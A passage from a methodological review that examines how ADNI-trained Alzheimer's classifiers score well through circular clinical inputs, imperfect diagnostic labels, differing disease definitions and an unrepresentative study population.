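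The AD group is harder to assess because Hashmi lists an average global CDR of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which does not fit ADNI's entry criteria. If everyone scored 0.5 or 1, an average that rounds to 1.0 would require at least nine in ten to score 1, and the standard deviation could not exceed 0.15. If half the group scored 0.5, the rule would classify 133 of the 266 correctly, and its accuracy over all three groups would be 1,477 out of 1,641, or 90%.

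Using the CDR-SB to separate MCI from AD improves on this. The rule is still one line long: a global CDR of 0 is CN, and above that a CDR-SB of 3 or less is MCI and 3.5 or more is AD. The CDR-SB averaged 1.5 in the MCI group (standard deviation 0.9) and 4.3 in the AD group (1.7). If the scores followed bell curves, about 97% of the MCI group and 73% of the AD group would fall on the correct side:

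(608 + 747 + 195) / 1,641 ≈ 94%

This is an estimate, and the real figure could be a few points lower. CDR-SB scores move in half-point steps and do not follow a normal distribution, the cut-off of 3.5 suits these particular averages, and some people with MCI may have had a global CDR of 0. Even so, by this estimate the rule matches an XGBoost model built in up to 544 rounds of trees. Hashmi compares the model with ten published classifiers but acknowledges not comparing it with structured clinical algorithms. Anyone with access to ADNI could run the rule on the same 247 people in a few minutes, and the difference between the two scores would show how much the machine learning added.

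### "External validation" and the feature rankings

Hashmi describes the AUC of 0.982 as a result "on external validation", but the test participants were a random subset of ADNI, so the validation was internal. Hashmi calls for tests on other cohorts in the limitations, and a test on Saudi patients is planned. Testing on another cohort might not reveal the circularity, because a circular model can also do well there if the doctors diagnose with the CDR.

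Hashmi's other argument rests on SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. For one person, an input's SHAP value is the average change in the model's output when that input is added, taken over the possible orders of adding the inputs. The values add up to the difference between this person's score and the model's average score. Hashmi averaged the absolute values over the test participants.

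| Rank | CN | MCI | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Global CDR (2.22) | Global CDR (1.42) | CDR-SB (1.12) |
| 2 | CDR-SB (0.64) | MMSE (0.46) | MMSE (0.94) |
| 3 | FAQ (0.13) | CDR-SB (0.32) | FAQ (0.33) |

Hashmi argues that these rankings support the model's clinical validity because they match established diagnostic criteria, but one could have predicted them from ADNI's entry rules alone. CN and MCI have the same MMSE range, and the model did not have the story-recall score, so the CDR is the only input whose cut-offs separate these two groups, and it dominates the CN column. MCI and AD can both have a global CDR of 0.5, so the global score often cannot separate them. Their MMSE ranges differ, and a higher CDR-SB indicates more impairment at the same global stage. Those two inputs lead the AD column, where the global CDR comes fifth, at 0.08. A model that had only learned ADNI's rules would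 produce these rankings, but a model that could diagnose new patients might produce them too, so the rankings cannot show which of the two Hashmi built.

The same problem undermines Hashmi's suggestion that MRI and genetic data may add little once the clinical scores are available. Hashmi's model outperformed earlier ones that used such data, including one with a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. The suggestion may be true for reproducing ADNI's labels, but it does not follow that the data add little to diagnosing the disease. Even a perfect measurement of amyloid and tau in the brain would look nearly useless in this comparison, because the label depends on the interview and the tests, and the model already has most of those scores.

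### Copying clinicians where clinicians are scarce

Doctors use cognitive scores, and a diagnostic aid that ignored them would lose useful information. *Anatomical Grounding*, the 2026 ADNI paper that points out the overlap between scores and diagnosis, also calls cognitive scores "legitimate clinical inputs". The scores help predict later diagnoses too. *Clinical Pathways Matter for Multimodal Deep Learning in Early Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Lu, Hammonds and Fernandez-Quilez, 2026) followed 416 ADNI participants who did not have dementia at first, 81 of whom were diagnosed with probable Alzheimer's disease within four years. The CDR from the first visit predicted this with an AUC of 0.84 and the MMSE with 0.85, compared with 0.63 for a model that used only MRI and 0.73 for amyloid in spinal fluid. Adding age, sex and MRI to the MMSE raised the AUC to 0.91.

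Some of this again follows from the definition, because doctors also used the CDR and the MMSE to make the later diagnosis. The CDR may also have added little to what the starting group already showed. Of the 162 people who began with MCI, 77 progressed, compared with 4 of the 254 who began as CN, so the starting group alone could predict progression with an AUC of about 0.85. Still, the difference between a nearly 50% risk and a 2% risk is useful to know, and it came from an interview and some paper tests.

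A model that reliably copied specialists could help in places without any. Nurses could collect the scores, and the model could do the part that ADNI leaves to an experienced neurologist or psychiatrist. This is the strongest argument for a model like Hashmi's, but it depends on who performs the CDR. Hashmi suggests that the global CDR alone may be enough in primary care, "where time is limited", to decide whom to refer to a specialist. But the CDR itself takes time, because the rater has to interview the patient and an informant and weigh what both report. ADNI accepts only participants whose study partner spends at least about ten hours a week with them. Under its current procedures manual, ADNI (2023), raters should have a bachelor's degree in psychology, social work or a related field, or well-documented experience with such interviews and tests. The manual also has a separate section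 on CDR certification.

So the rater need not be a doctor, which makes the idea more realistic. But a clinic still has to find and train one, and that person can then read the stage of impairment directly off the CDR. To be useful, the model would have to improve on the rater's own conclusion. A clinic without a trained rater doesn't have the model's two most important inputs.

A convincing study would take place in clinics with few specialists. Local staff would rate patients as they arrived, and the model would use those ratings. Specialists who had not seen the ratings would then diagnose the same patients, preferably with biomarker results. The researchers would compare the specialists' diagnoses with the output of both the model and the one-line rule, to find out whether the clinic needs the model. Two people would also need to rate some of the patients separately, because the model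 relies so heavily on the global CDR that a rater's choice between 0 and 0.5 could move a patient from CN to MCI.

A version without the CDR, using only the MMSE, the MoCA and the activities questionnaire, would also be worth testing. These are easier to collect, and staff in an ordinary practice could plausibly supply them, though the MMSE would still overlap with the diagnosis. Hashmi reports no such version.

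### What accuracy remains without the scores

*Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* ranks ADNI's variables by how much they overlap with the diagnosis. The CDR-SB, the MMSE, an 11-item cognitive scale and a word-list memory test overlap most. Proteins in spinal fluid and PET results are in the middle, because they reflect the disease but aren't part of ADNI's criteria. Brain volumes, age and the Alzheimer's risk gene APOE4 overlap least. Three of the nine inputs that Li and colleagues used are in the group that overlaps most.

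The paper then compares models from the two ends of this ranking. It uses 1,075 MRI scans from ADNI's first phase, split so that no person appears in more than one part. The test set had 21 scans from each of the three groups, so guessing would be 33% accurate across all three and 50% accurate between any two.

| Inputs | CN, MCI, AD | AD against CN | MCI against CN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI and cognitive scores | 87.3% | 95.2% | 83.3% |
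| MRI and brain volumes | 73.0% | 83.3% | 78.6% |
| MRI alone | 58.7% | 85.7% | 73.8% |
| MRI alone, cropped to the memory region | 65.1% | 88.1% | 81.0% |

In the two-group comparisons, the MRI-only models used brain volumes in training but not in testing. Replacing the cognitive scores with brain volumes lowered the three-group accuracy by 14 points, from 87.3% to 73%. The paper treats the 87.3% as an upper bound, not as evidence that the model could interpret the scans. With only 63 test scans, each three-group figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way, but the 73% is close to what Tanzi and colleagues reached without cognitive scores. Without those scores, the model keeps most of its accuracy on the easier task of separating AD from CN, because shrinkage is usually visible on a scan by the time someone has dementia.

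The experiment also suggests that training with the cognitive scores can make a model worse at classifying scans. One training step matched each scan with the same person's tabular data, either the cognitive scores or the brain volumes. The researchers then tested the image part of the model alone on MCI against CN. It classified 31 of 42 scans correctly after training with volumes, but 22, close to guessing, after training with cognitive scores. They think this is because the scores nearly determine the label, so the model can fit the labels while learning little from the image. The nine-scan difference comes from a single run, and they call it suggestive.

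Leaving the scores out of the inputs gives a fairer test of what a scan contributes, but the labels stay the same, and ADNI's clinicians used those scores to help assign them. ADNI wrote in its 2016 protocol that clinical and cognitive measures "lack both sensitivity and specificity to detect AD pathology". A scan-based model with 100% accuracy would match the clinicians' diagnoses every time, including when they were wrong about the disease.

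## How well the clinical diagnosis matches the disease in the brain

ADNI's clinicians make their diagnoses without amyloid or tau measurements. They can judge fairly well whether someone is impaired, but they have more trouble telling whether Alzheimer's disease is the cause. A pathologist can answer that most firmly after the patient has died.

### Diagnoses checked at autopsy

Beach, Monsell and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease*, compared clinical diagnoses with autopsy findings. In records from more than 30 US research centres, covering 2005 to 2010, they found 1,198 people with both a standard clinical assessment and an autopsy. They excluded 279 who had no dementia or lacked key data, leaving 919. Neurologists had last seen these patients about a year before death, on average. They had diagnosed 526 with "probable" and 122 with "possible"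 Alzheimer's disease, and 271 with something else, using criteria from 1984 that ADNI also adopted for its AD group.

Pathologists rate Alzheimer's disease by the density of neuritic plaques (amyloid deposits surrounded by damaged nerve fibres) and by how far tangles have spread, which they grade in Braak stages up to VI. Beach and colleagues combined the two measures in four ways, and the loosest and strictest combinations give the full range of their results.

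| Autopsy definition of the disease | Brains that met it | "Probable" counted as AD: sensitivity / specificity | "Probable" or "possible" counted as AD: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or frequent plaques, Braak stage III or higher | 618 | 70.9% / 70.8% | 82.7% / 54.5% |
| Frequent plaques, Braak stage V or VI | 427 | 76.6% / 59.5% | 87.3% / 44.3% |

Of the 526 people with a "probable AD" diagnosis, 438 (83%) had the disease by the looser autopsy definition, the minimum usually considered enough to explain dementia, and 327 (62%) had it by the stricter one. By the looser definition, sorting patients into "probable AD" and everything else was correct for 651 of the 919 (71%). Diagnosing all 919 with AD would have been correct for 67%.

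According to the researchers' slides for *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, 88 people had a "probable" diagnosis but too little Alzheimer's pathology. The most common findings among them were frontotemporal degeneration, tangles without plaques, damaged blood vessels, Lewy body disease and hippocampal sclerosis (scarring of the hippocampus). The opposite error was more frequent. Of the 271 people whom neurologists thought had another disease, 107 (39%) met the minimum threshold for Alzheimer's pathology. The sample is not typical of ordinary care, since 23 of those 271 had prion diseases such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which most doctors never see. Centres probably autopsied puzzling cases more often than straightforward ones.

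In a smaller comparison within ADNI, Perrin, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Neuropathology Core*, examined the first 100 brains that participants donated. Clinicians had attributed symptoms to Alzheimer's disease in 91 of these people by the end of their lives, and 72 of the 91 (79%) had enough Alzheimer's pathology to account for dementia, as did four of the other nine. The clinical diagnosis was therefore right for 77 of the 100 people (72 with the disease and 5 without), while diagnosing everyone with Alzheimer's disease would have been right for 76.

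Perrin and colleagues call the 79% figure specificity, but it is the positive predictive value. The specificity was 5 of 24, or 21%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 24 people, and ADNI had recruited people who looked like Alzheimer's patients. All 15 people with a plain Alzheimer's diagnosis but little or no Alzheimer's pathology had some other brain disease that could impair thinking, so the clinicians were right that these people were ill but wrong about the cause.

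The error rate of clinical diagnosis differs between populations with different causes of dementia. *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil* covers 287 people with dementia, and the clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease matched the autopsy in 61%. Vascular disease alone explained 74 of the dementias, but clinicians had diagnosed 26 of those people with Alzheimer's and 22 with vascular dementia.

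### ADNI participants without amyloid

Few ADNI participants have had an autopsy, but many have had an amyloid PET scan. Landau, Horng and colleagues (2016), in *Amyloid negativity in patients with clinically diagnosed Alzheimer disease and MCI*, found no significant amyloid in 27 of 177 people labelled AD (15%) and 74 of 217 with late MCI (34%). To check the scans, they looked at spinal fluid from the amyloid-negative people who had given it. About three quarters were negative on that test too: 14 of 19 with AD and 36 of 49 with MCI. The scan may have missed early disease in some of the rest, but for most, both tests indicated that the hallmark protein was absent.

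Over an average of 1.4 years, 11% of the amyloid-negative MCI group progressed to an AD diagnosis, compared with 45% of the amyloid-positive group. Landau and colleagues suspect that some amyloid-negative participants had vascular disease or depression, since this group was more often taking antidepressants. They expect such cases to be more common in the general population because ADNI excluded people with major depression or mainly vascular dementia. *The value of FDG combined with PiB PET* reports that 26 of 94 memory clinic patients with a clinical diagnosis of AD (28%) had a negative amyloid scan. ADNI's diagnostic labels are probably more accurate than those of many clinics.

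Vidal, Myall and colleagues (2026), in *Thalamic nuclei insights into Alzheimer's disease*, sorted a larger ADNI sample of 1,327 participants by diagnosis and amyloid scan. They found no significant amyloid in 31 of 200 people with dementia, almost the same share as ten years earlier, and in 254 of 530 with MCI. The MCI share rose to 48%, probably in part because they included early MCI, where memory problems are milder. Of the 597 cognitively normal participants, 156 (26%) had a positive scan.

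The AD group of Landau and colleagues included 27 amyloid-negative people. On average, they had the same MMSE score as the amyloid-positive patients, 22.6, and hippocampi about as small. A model that uses those two measurements will classify them as AD, and this will be scored as correct because their clinical diagnosis is AD. The groups did differ in the gene variant APOE4, which 4% of the amyloid-negative patients and 75% of the amyloid-positive patients carried. But a model that used the gene to move the amyloid-negative patients out of the AD class would lose accuracy.

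### What a wrong label does to a score

Suppose that a two-class label is right for 80 people in 100, close to what the autopsies suggest for an AD diagnosis, and that a classifier agrees with the label for 91. It disagrees with the label for the other nine. Let x be the number of those nine whose label is wrong. With only two classes, a classifier that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. It is also right whenever it agrees with a correct label, and it does that for 80 − (9 − x) people. Altogether it is right about

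(80 − (9 − x)) + x = 71 + 2x

people. Since x can be anything from 0 to 9, true accuracy lies between 71% and 89%. In general, with agreement a and label accuracy r, the lower limit is a + r − 1 and the upper limit is 1 − |a − r|, as long as a and r add up to more than 1.

The 91% accuracy does not determine x, the number of the nine disagreements that fall on wrong labels. If the classifier's disagreements were unrelated to the label errors, x would be a fifth of nine, or 1.8, and true accuracy would be about 75%. To get near 89%, the classifier would have to disagree with the labels almost only where they are wrong. That can happen to some extent when the errors are haphazard, for example when a tired rater scores one interview badly. A random forest trained on a thousand people will not learn that mistake, and its answer for that patient may be better than the doctor's.

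Systematic errors have the opposite effect. If clinicians regularly mistake hippocampal sclerosis for Alzheimer's disease, many patients with hippocampal sclerosis are labelled AD in the training data, and the classifier learns to repeat the mistake. The same happens if its inputs are the clinicians' own scores, as in Hashmi's model, because a misleading interview affects both the diagnosis and the scores. The ADNI findings point mostly to systematic errors, so the lower half of the range is more plausible.

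If 20 of 100 people have the wrong clinical label, a perfect test of the disease would agree with only 80 labels and have a published accuracy of 80%. A classifier with a published accuracy of 91% would rank higher, although it must have repeated at least 11 of the wrong labels. With two classes, its accuracy against the disease itself would be between 71% and 89%. With three classes the lower limit is the same, but the upper limit is harder to reach because a classifier can reject a wrong label and still choose another wrong class.

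### Two definitions of Alzheimer's disease

Measuring how well a clinical diagnosis matches the disease requires an agreed definition of the disease, and there has not been one since 2007. Three groups have revised the diagnostic criteria nine times since then, according to *Changing definitions of disease*. The two definitions now competing both date from 2024.

In 2024, a workgroup of the Alzheimer's Association, a US charity, published *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues). Under these criteria, one abnormal result on a "Core 1" biomarker, a category that includes amyloid PET, is enough to establish the diagnosis. Symptoms determine the stage, and a person with none can have the disease. The workgroup argues that the disease begins years before anyone notices it and that similar symptoms can have other causes. Drugs that remove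 amyloid have also made it useful in practice to know who has amyloid.

The International Working Group, a panel of Alzheimer's researchers, responded within months in *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that a diagnosis should require both positive biomarkers and symptoms that fit the disease. Most people with positive biomarkers and normal cognition would be considered "at risk" rather than diagnosed. *From clinical judgment to biology*, an opinion piece by a clinician who agrees, gives two reasons: not everyone with a positive result develops symptoms, and results vary with the marker and the laboratory.

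The counts by Vidal and colleagues show how ADNI's labels change under each definition. In the table, the amyloid scan is the biomarker, and the symptoms of impaired people with amyloid are assumed to fit the disease.

| ADNI label | Amyloid scan | People | Alzheimer's Association | International Working Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN | Negative | 441 | No Alzheimer's disease | No Alzheimer's disease |
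| CN | Positive | 156 | Alzheimer's disease | Usually at risk only |
| MCI | Negative | 254 | No Alzheimer's disease | No Alzheimer's disease |
| MCI | Positive | 276 | Alzheimer's disease | Alzheimer's disease |
| Dementia | Negative | 31 | No Alzheimer's disease | No Alzheimer's disease |
| Dementia | Positive | 169 | Alzheimer's disease | Alzheimer's disease |

Under both definitions, half of the people labeled MCI have the disease, so a model that recognizes MCI perfectly detects a degree of impairment but not its cause. Excluding MCI, as many papers do, leaves 797 people. If AD is supposed to mean "has the disease" and CN "does not", the labels are right for 610 of them (77%) by the Alzheimer's Association's definition and for 766 (96%) by the International Working Group's. A classifier that agreed with 91% of those labels would have a true accuracy between 68% and 86% by the first definition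 and between 87% and 95% by the second.

Under the Alzheimer's Association's definition, adjusting the cut-off can't repair an old CN-against-AD classifier, because a quarter of the people labelled normal in its training data have the disease despite normal cognitive scores. The classifier needs new labels and probably new inputs, such as blood or spinal-fluid proteins. For the International Working Group's purposes, the old classifier could still help to find people with suspicious symptoms, but a biomarker test would then have to confirm the cause.

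New labels can be circular too, if the classifier is given a measure that was used to define them. Vidal and colleagues trained a random forest to separate 597 cognitively normal people from people with MCI or dementia whose amyloid level was above a cut-off. The model used amyloid level, age, sex and education, and reached 69.6%, or 73.0% once they added the volume of one small nucleus in the thalamus, deep in the brain. Everyone below the cut-off was cognitively normal by design, so amyloid level alone determined the label for 441 of the 1,042 people. This is the same incorporation bias as in Hashmi's study, with amyloid in place of the CDR.

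### The patients whom MRI models missed

In a 2026 study, Kun Zhao of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and colleagues examined the errors of models that identify Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. They used 3,258 scans from seven datasets: 1,391 from people with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, 1,662 from healthy controls and 205 from people with other degenerative brain diseases. They trained several kinds of model, tested them by cross-validation and across datasets, and identified people whom different models misclassified in the same way. *How Well Can AI-Based CAD Models Identify Alzheimer's Disease?*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes the study.

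The models classified 223 people with an Alzheimer's diagnosis, 16% of the total, as healthy. As a group, these people had amyloid and tau levels comparable to those of the patients whom the models classified correctly, but they had little brain shrinkage and better MMSE scores. On this evidence, although many ADNI patients have no amyloid, most of these diagnoses were right and the models were wrong because they relied on shrinkage.

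Zhao interprets the 223 as a distinct subgroup with resilient brains, meaning that they withstand the disease unusually well. That fits, but they could also be at an earlier stage of the disease, which would explain their lesser shrinkage and higher scores. One scan per person cannot distinguish slow damage from recent damage. Follow-up scans would help, since resilient people should stay well for longer than people early in the disease. Some of the 223 did better than some healthy controls, so they may not all have had dementia when clinicians diagnosed it. Group averages can also hide a minority without amyloid.

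These are disagreements with labels that were probably correct, so they add nothing to x. In the amyloid-negative patients with small hippocampi, an MRI model agrees with a label that is probably wrong. Both kinds of case push a scan-based classifier's true accuracy towards the lower bound.

In *Associations between structural neuroimaging markers and neuropathology of Alzheimer's Disease*, Frenzel, Teipel and Grabe tested such a classifier against autopsy findings. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on 169 brain measurements to separate AD from CN in ADNI's first phase. They computed its score from the last MRI of 805 people who later died, most of them from other US research centres. The score had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the severity of Alzheimer's pathology, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, versus 0.28 for the volume of the memory region alone. After adjustment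 for age and other factors, people with a high score had 11 times the odds of more severe pathology compared with people with a low score. The model therefore learned something about the disease itself from the clinical labels. A correlation of 0.43 still leaves many people in the wrong order, although the delay between scan and death, a median of 4.6 years, must have weakened it.

### The price of a better reference standard

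Autopsy is the best way to check a clinical diagnosis against the disease in the brain, but it takes the longest. ADNI began without a brain-donation programme, and its consent forms did not mention donation until shortly before the third phase in 2016. By the end of 2018 it had 94 brains. Extra grants, a full-time coordinator and a search for donations already held by other centres brought this to 224 by 2024, about 9% of the people who had enrolled in the phases before ADNI4. Of the first 100 donors, 96 were non-Hispanic White and 76 were men. Testing a classifier against these brains alone would cover only a narrow group, most of whom had moderate or severe dementia when they died.

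Biomarkers can detect the disease during life, but PET is expensive and not available everywhere, as the radiologist Ilya Nasrallah points out in RSNA's article, and a spinal tap is invasive. Blood tests are cheaper and becoming more common, though they need their own validation. The review *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease* notes that the Alzheimer's Association's criteria are not a step-by-step protocol for every care setting, partly because many places cannot offer the tests. If researchers score classifiers only on people who have had these tests, they leave out patients at clinics without a PET scanner, for whom a cheap classifier might be most useful.

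Even within ADNI, requiring complete data excludes many participants. One analysis by Vidal and colleagues required spinal-fluid results and a full set of cognitive tests as well as the amyloid scan, and only 664 of their 1,327 participants had all three. The amyloid-negative dementia group, which matters most for finding wrong labels, fell from 31 people to 14.

An amyloid test also doesn't show whether another disease is contributing to a person's dementia. Perrin and colleagues judged that 46 of 75 people with both dementia and substantial Alzheimer's pathology (61%) had a further disease, such as Lewy body disease or small strokes, that had probably contributed to the dementia. A positive amyloid scan would be correct for all 75 but would not detect the other disease in those 46.

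Any team with ADNI access could run an easier check. It would keep the clinical labels, take the participants who have an amyloid scan, and count how many of the classifier's disagreements with the label involve people whose scan also contradicts the label. That count estimates x. The estimate would be rough because the AD group has so few amyloid-negative people, but it would narrow a range that is otherwise 18 points wide.

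## Who was enrolled in ADNI and who comes to a clinic

Even if every diagnosis in ADNI were correct, a classifier's accuracy on ADNI data would apply only to the kind of people ADNI enrolled. Many memory clinic patients would not have qualified for the study.

### Entry rules for a study modelled on drug trials

ADNI's 2016 protocol for its third phase required new participants to be between 55 and 90 and to agree to repeated MRI scans, at least two PET scans and at least one spinal tap. Each participant also needed a study partner who spent at least ten hours a week with them and came to every clinic visit. Someone who lives alone and sees a daughter on Sundays might not have met that condition. A pacemaker ruled a person out because of the MRI magnet.

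ADNI excluded people with a significant neurological disease other than Alzheimer's, such as Parkinson's disease, dementia from multiple strokes, a brain tumour, a seizure disorder or lasting damage from a head injury. It also excluded people with schizophrenia, people with an unstable medical condition and residents of skilled nursing facilities. Klöppel and colleagues used much looser criteria in their Freiburg study because they wanted patients typical of a memory clinic.

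| | ADNI, third phase | Freiburg clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 55 to 90 | Over 40 |
| Stroke | No infarct on the MRI scan, and at most 4 points on a checklist for vascular disease | Allowed |
| Depression | No major depression in the past year, and fewer than 6 points on a depression questionnaire | Allowed |
| Alcohol abuse | None in the past two years | Past abuse allowed |
| Second informant | Study partner, at least ten hours a week | Relatives, when available |
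| Spinal tap | At least one | Only if the doctors were still unsure |

Freiburg excluded a patient for stroke, depression or past alcohol abuse only when doctors judged it to be the sole cause of the symptoms.

The two studies also recruited participants differently. Doctors had referred the Freiburg patients because their thinking was getting worse. ADNI's third phase had about 59 sites, and its protocol called for recruiting new participants partly through registries of research volunteers. ADNI's sites are mostly in large academic medical centres, according to Rivera Mindt, Arentoft and colleagues (2024), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative‐4 (ADNI‐4) Engagement Core*.

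ADNI's enrollment rules made sense for its purpose. A drug that removes amyloid will not help someone whose memory is failing because of strokes, and including such people would have made it harder to measure how Alzheimer's disease progresses. Aisen and colleagues report that ADNI participants resembled those in Alzheimer's drug trials. Based on an earlier trial, they had expected 16% of people with MCI to develop dementia each year, and ADNI's first phase matched that rate. ADNI would therefore be close to the right population for testing a classifier that screens volunteers for drug trials, but a claim about patients in a clinic needs evidence from people like them.

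### The patients a clinic sees

Klöppel and colleagues' final sample had 166 patients: 122 with Alzheimer's disease, 12 with frontotemporal dementia, 4 with Lewy body dementia and 28 with MCI. Of the 138 with dementia, 16 (12%) had a kind that ADNI's rules exclude. This is only a rough estimate of the share in the clinic's full caseload, because the study did not include patients who arrived with an earlier scan.

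Other causes of dementia are more common elsewhere. In the Brazilian autopsy series, vascular disease alone explained about a quarter of dementia cases. ADNI tried to exclude people with vascular dementia, but it could not exclude those with mixed disease, which often becomes apparent only at autopsy, as it did in many of ADNI's brain donors.

The Freiburg patients were also more severely impaired. Those with Alzheimer's disease had a mean MMSE score of 20.4 (SD 4.1), compared with 23.1 (SD 2.0) for the ADNI patients whose scans Klöppel and colleagues used for training. If the Freiburg scores were normally distributed, about four in ten of these patients would have scored below 20, the lowest score ADNI accepts for its AD group.

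ADNI participants differ most from clinic patients in how many are cognitively healthy. In ADNI, 40% of participants were cognitively normal when they enrolled. The Freiburg study did not include referred patients without cognitive impairment, and the researchers had to advertise for their 18 healthy volunteers. *Differences in amyloid PET positivity based on ethnoracial group* describes 5,757 patients in New IDEAS, a US study of amyloid scans. Of these, 63% had MCI and 37% had dementia, with no healthy comparison group.

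ADNI also differs from the general population. *Temporalis muscle biomarkers from routine brain MRI and risk of dementia* compares 750 ADNI participants with 532 from ARIC, a long-running study that recruited in four US communities.

| | ADNI | ARIC |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| Women | 42% | 53% |
| Black participants | 7% | 24% |
| APOE4 carriers | 42% | 34% |
| Average MMSE | 27.9 | 26.7 |

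More people in the ADNI sample carried the Alzheimer's risk gene, yet their average MMSE score was higher.

### One cut-off, two comparison groups

Spectrum bias is the effect of such selection on a test's accuracy. A test looks more accurate at separating people who are plainly ill from people who are plainly well than at sorting the patients in between.

Hippocampal volume is a simple example. *Algorithmic Fairness of Machine Learning Models for Alzheimer Disease Progression* (Yuan, Linn and Hubbard, 2023) lists average volumes for ADNI participants by change in diagnosis. The average was 7.32 cm³ (standard deviation 0.92) for people who stayed cognitively normal and 5.91 cm³ (1.11) for people who went from MCI to dementia. A sensible cut-off is about halfway between, at 6.6 cm³, with smaller volumes classified as Alzheimer's disease.

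If the volumes follow bell curves, the share of each group below the cut-off depends on how many standard deviations separate the cut-off from the group's average. The cut-off is (7.32 − 6.6)/0.92 = 0.78 standard deviations below the healthy group's average, so 22% of that group fall below it. People whose MCI stayed stable had an average of 6.97 cm³ and a standard deviation of 1.11 cm³. The cut-off is 0.33 standard deviations below their average, so 37% of them fall below it.

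| Group | Average volume | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed cognitively normal | 7.32 cm³ | 22% |
| Had MCI, stayed stable | 6.97 cm³ | 37% |
| Went from MCI to dementia | 5.91 cm³ | 73% |

If a team tests this cut-off on 100 people who developed dementia and 100 healthy volunteers, the cut-off correctly classifies 73 of the first group and 78 of the second, an accuracy of about 76%. If the team replaces the volunteers with 100 people with stable MCI, who also have a memory complaint, it correctly classifies 73 and 63, or 68%. The AUC falls from 0.84 to 0.75. The test is the same in both comparisons, and half the people in each have the disease, so the drop isn't due to prevalence, which has its own effect.

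Clinics also see patients at an earlier stage. If their hippocampi had shrunk only half as far, to an average of about 6.6 cm³, the cut-off would detect about half of them. Accuracy against the stable MCI group would then be about 57%, slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some of the 37% are not false alarms, because some people with stable MCI have Alzheimer's disease that has not yet progressed. But the stable group had already passed ADNI's exclusions. A clinic would also see patients with frontotemporal dementia or hippocampal sclerosis, which can shrink the hippocampus too, and a volume cut-off would often label these patients as having Alzheimer's.

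Spectrum bias can also make a test look worse than it is. The Freiburg patients with Alzheimer's disease had lower MMSE scores than ADNI's, so their hippocampi were probably smaller, and the cut-off would detect more of them. Whether a classifier does better or worse in a clinic depends on how much accuracy it loses at the healthy end of the spectrum and gains at the severe end. Researchers can measure this directly by testing classifiers on hospital patients, and some have found considerable losses.

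### Differences in age and schooling

The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence-based biomarkers for the diagnosis and treatment of neurological conditions* reports criticisms that ADNI has few people with dementias other than Alzheimer's and few from minority groups. The first criticism concerns the range of diseases represented and the second concerns demographics, so they need different remedies.

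Demographic differences can cause a classifier to misclassify healthy people. The hippocampus shrinks with age, so a healthy woman of 88 may fall below a cut-off that suits people of 70. Researchers can often correct for this, as Klöppel and colleagues did by removing the effects of age, sex and head size from the scans before training. But if the training data contain hardly any patients with depression or stroke, the model can't learn what their brains look like, even with such corrections.

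Education is harder to correct for, because ADNI has so few people with little schooling. Hashmi lists an average of 16.5 years of education for the CN group, 15.8 for MCI and 15.0 for AD, where 16 years corresponds to finishing a four-year US college degree. Hashmi also acknowledges that the model may apply less well elsewhere because the cohort is mostly White and highly educated. ADNI adjusts its story-recall cut-offs for education but not its MMSE ranges, although it may make exceptions for people with less than eight years of schooling. A retired farm worker with nine years of school could score 25 on the MMSE for reasons unrelated to disease, and a model trained on graduates would treat that score as a sign of disease.

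### The race column that Li and colleagues deleted

In the data that Li and colleagues used, 14,944 of 16,222 rows (92%) belonged to White participants, so they removed race from the inputs. This was reasonable, and many researchers would leave race out of a diagnostic model anyway.

The race column could also have been used to check whether the model was less accurate for some groups. The 1,278 rows not labelled White make up only 8% of the data, so a model can do badly on them with little effect on its overall accuracy. The reported 91% could come from a model that classifies 93.7% of White participants' rows and 60% of the others correctly, or from one that classifies 91% of both correctly. The paper doesn't report accuracy by race, so readers cannot tell which.

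Deleting the race column does not make a model treat everyone alike, because the inputs still include test scores, which vary with schooling and language. Anyone with access to ADNI could match race back to the predictions to compare results by race, but at about five visits per person, the 1,278 rows probably come from only about 240 people.

### Progression models by sex, race and ethnicity

Yuan and colleagues did check the subgroups. They used 1,730 ADNI participants with at least two visits, of whom 1,599 were White, 77 Black, 29 Asian and 25 of another or unknown race. Across these groups, 69 were Hispanic. They tested logistic regression, an SVM and a recurrent neural network, which processes visits in order. The models predicted each person's later diagnoses, not their current one, from the usual inputs of cognitive scores, brain volumes, PET and spinal-fluid results. The researchers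 split the data by person into ten parts and used each part once for testing.

Yuan and colleagues compared groups on three measures. Equal opportunity means that the model has the same sensitivity in each group, so it identifies an equal share of the people who get worse. Equalised odds also requires equal false alarm rates. Demographic parity means that the model predicts decline equally often in each group. The researchers point out that a model cannot meet all three if the groups differ in how often they decline, and that demographic parity may then be undesirable.

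Differences between men and women were mostly small, although all three models had 10 to 15 percentage points higher sensitivity for women when predicting progression from CN to MCI. The gaps by race and ethnicity were larger. The table lists how many percentage points lower sensitivity was than in the comparison group, and how many people in the smaller group got worse.

| Group and comparison | Change in diagnosis | People who changed | Logistic regression | SVM | Neural network |
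|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, against non-Hispanic | CN to MCI | 5 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 20.9 |
| Hispanic, against non-Hispanic | MCI to AD | 10 | 48.2 | 36.6 | 24.1 |
| Black, against White | MCI to AD | 7 | 14.5 | 12.3 | 28.4 |

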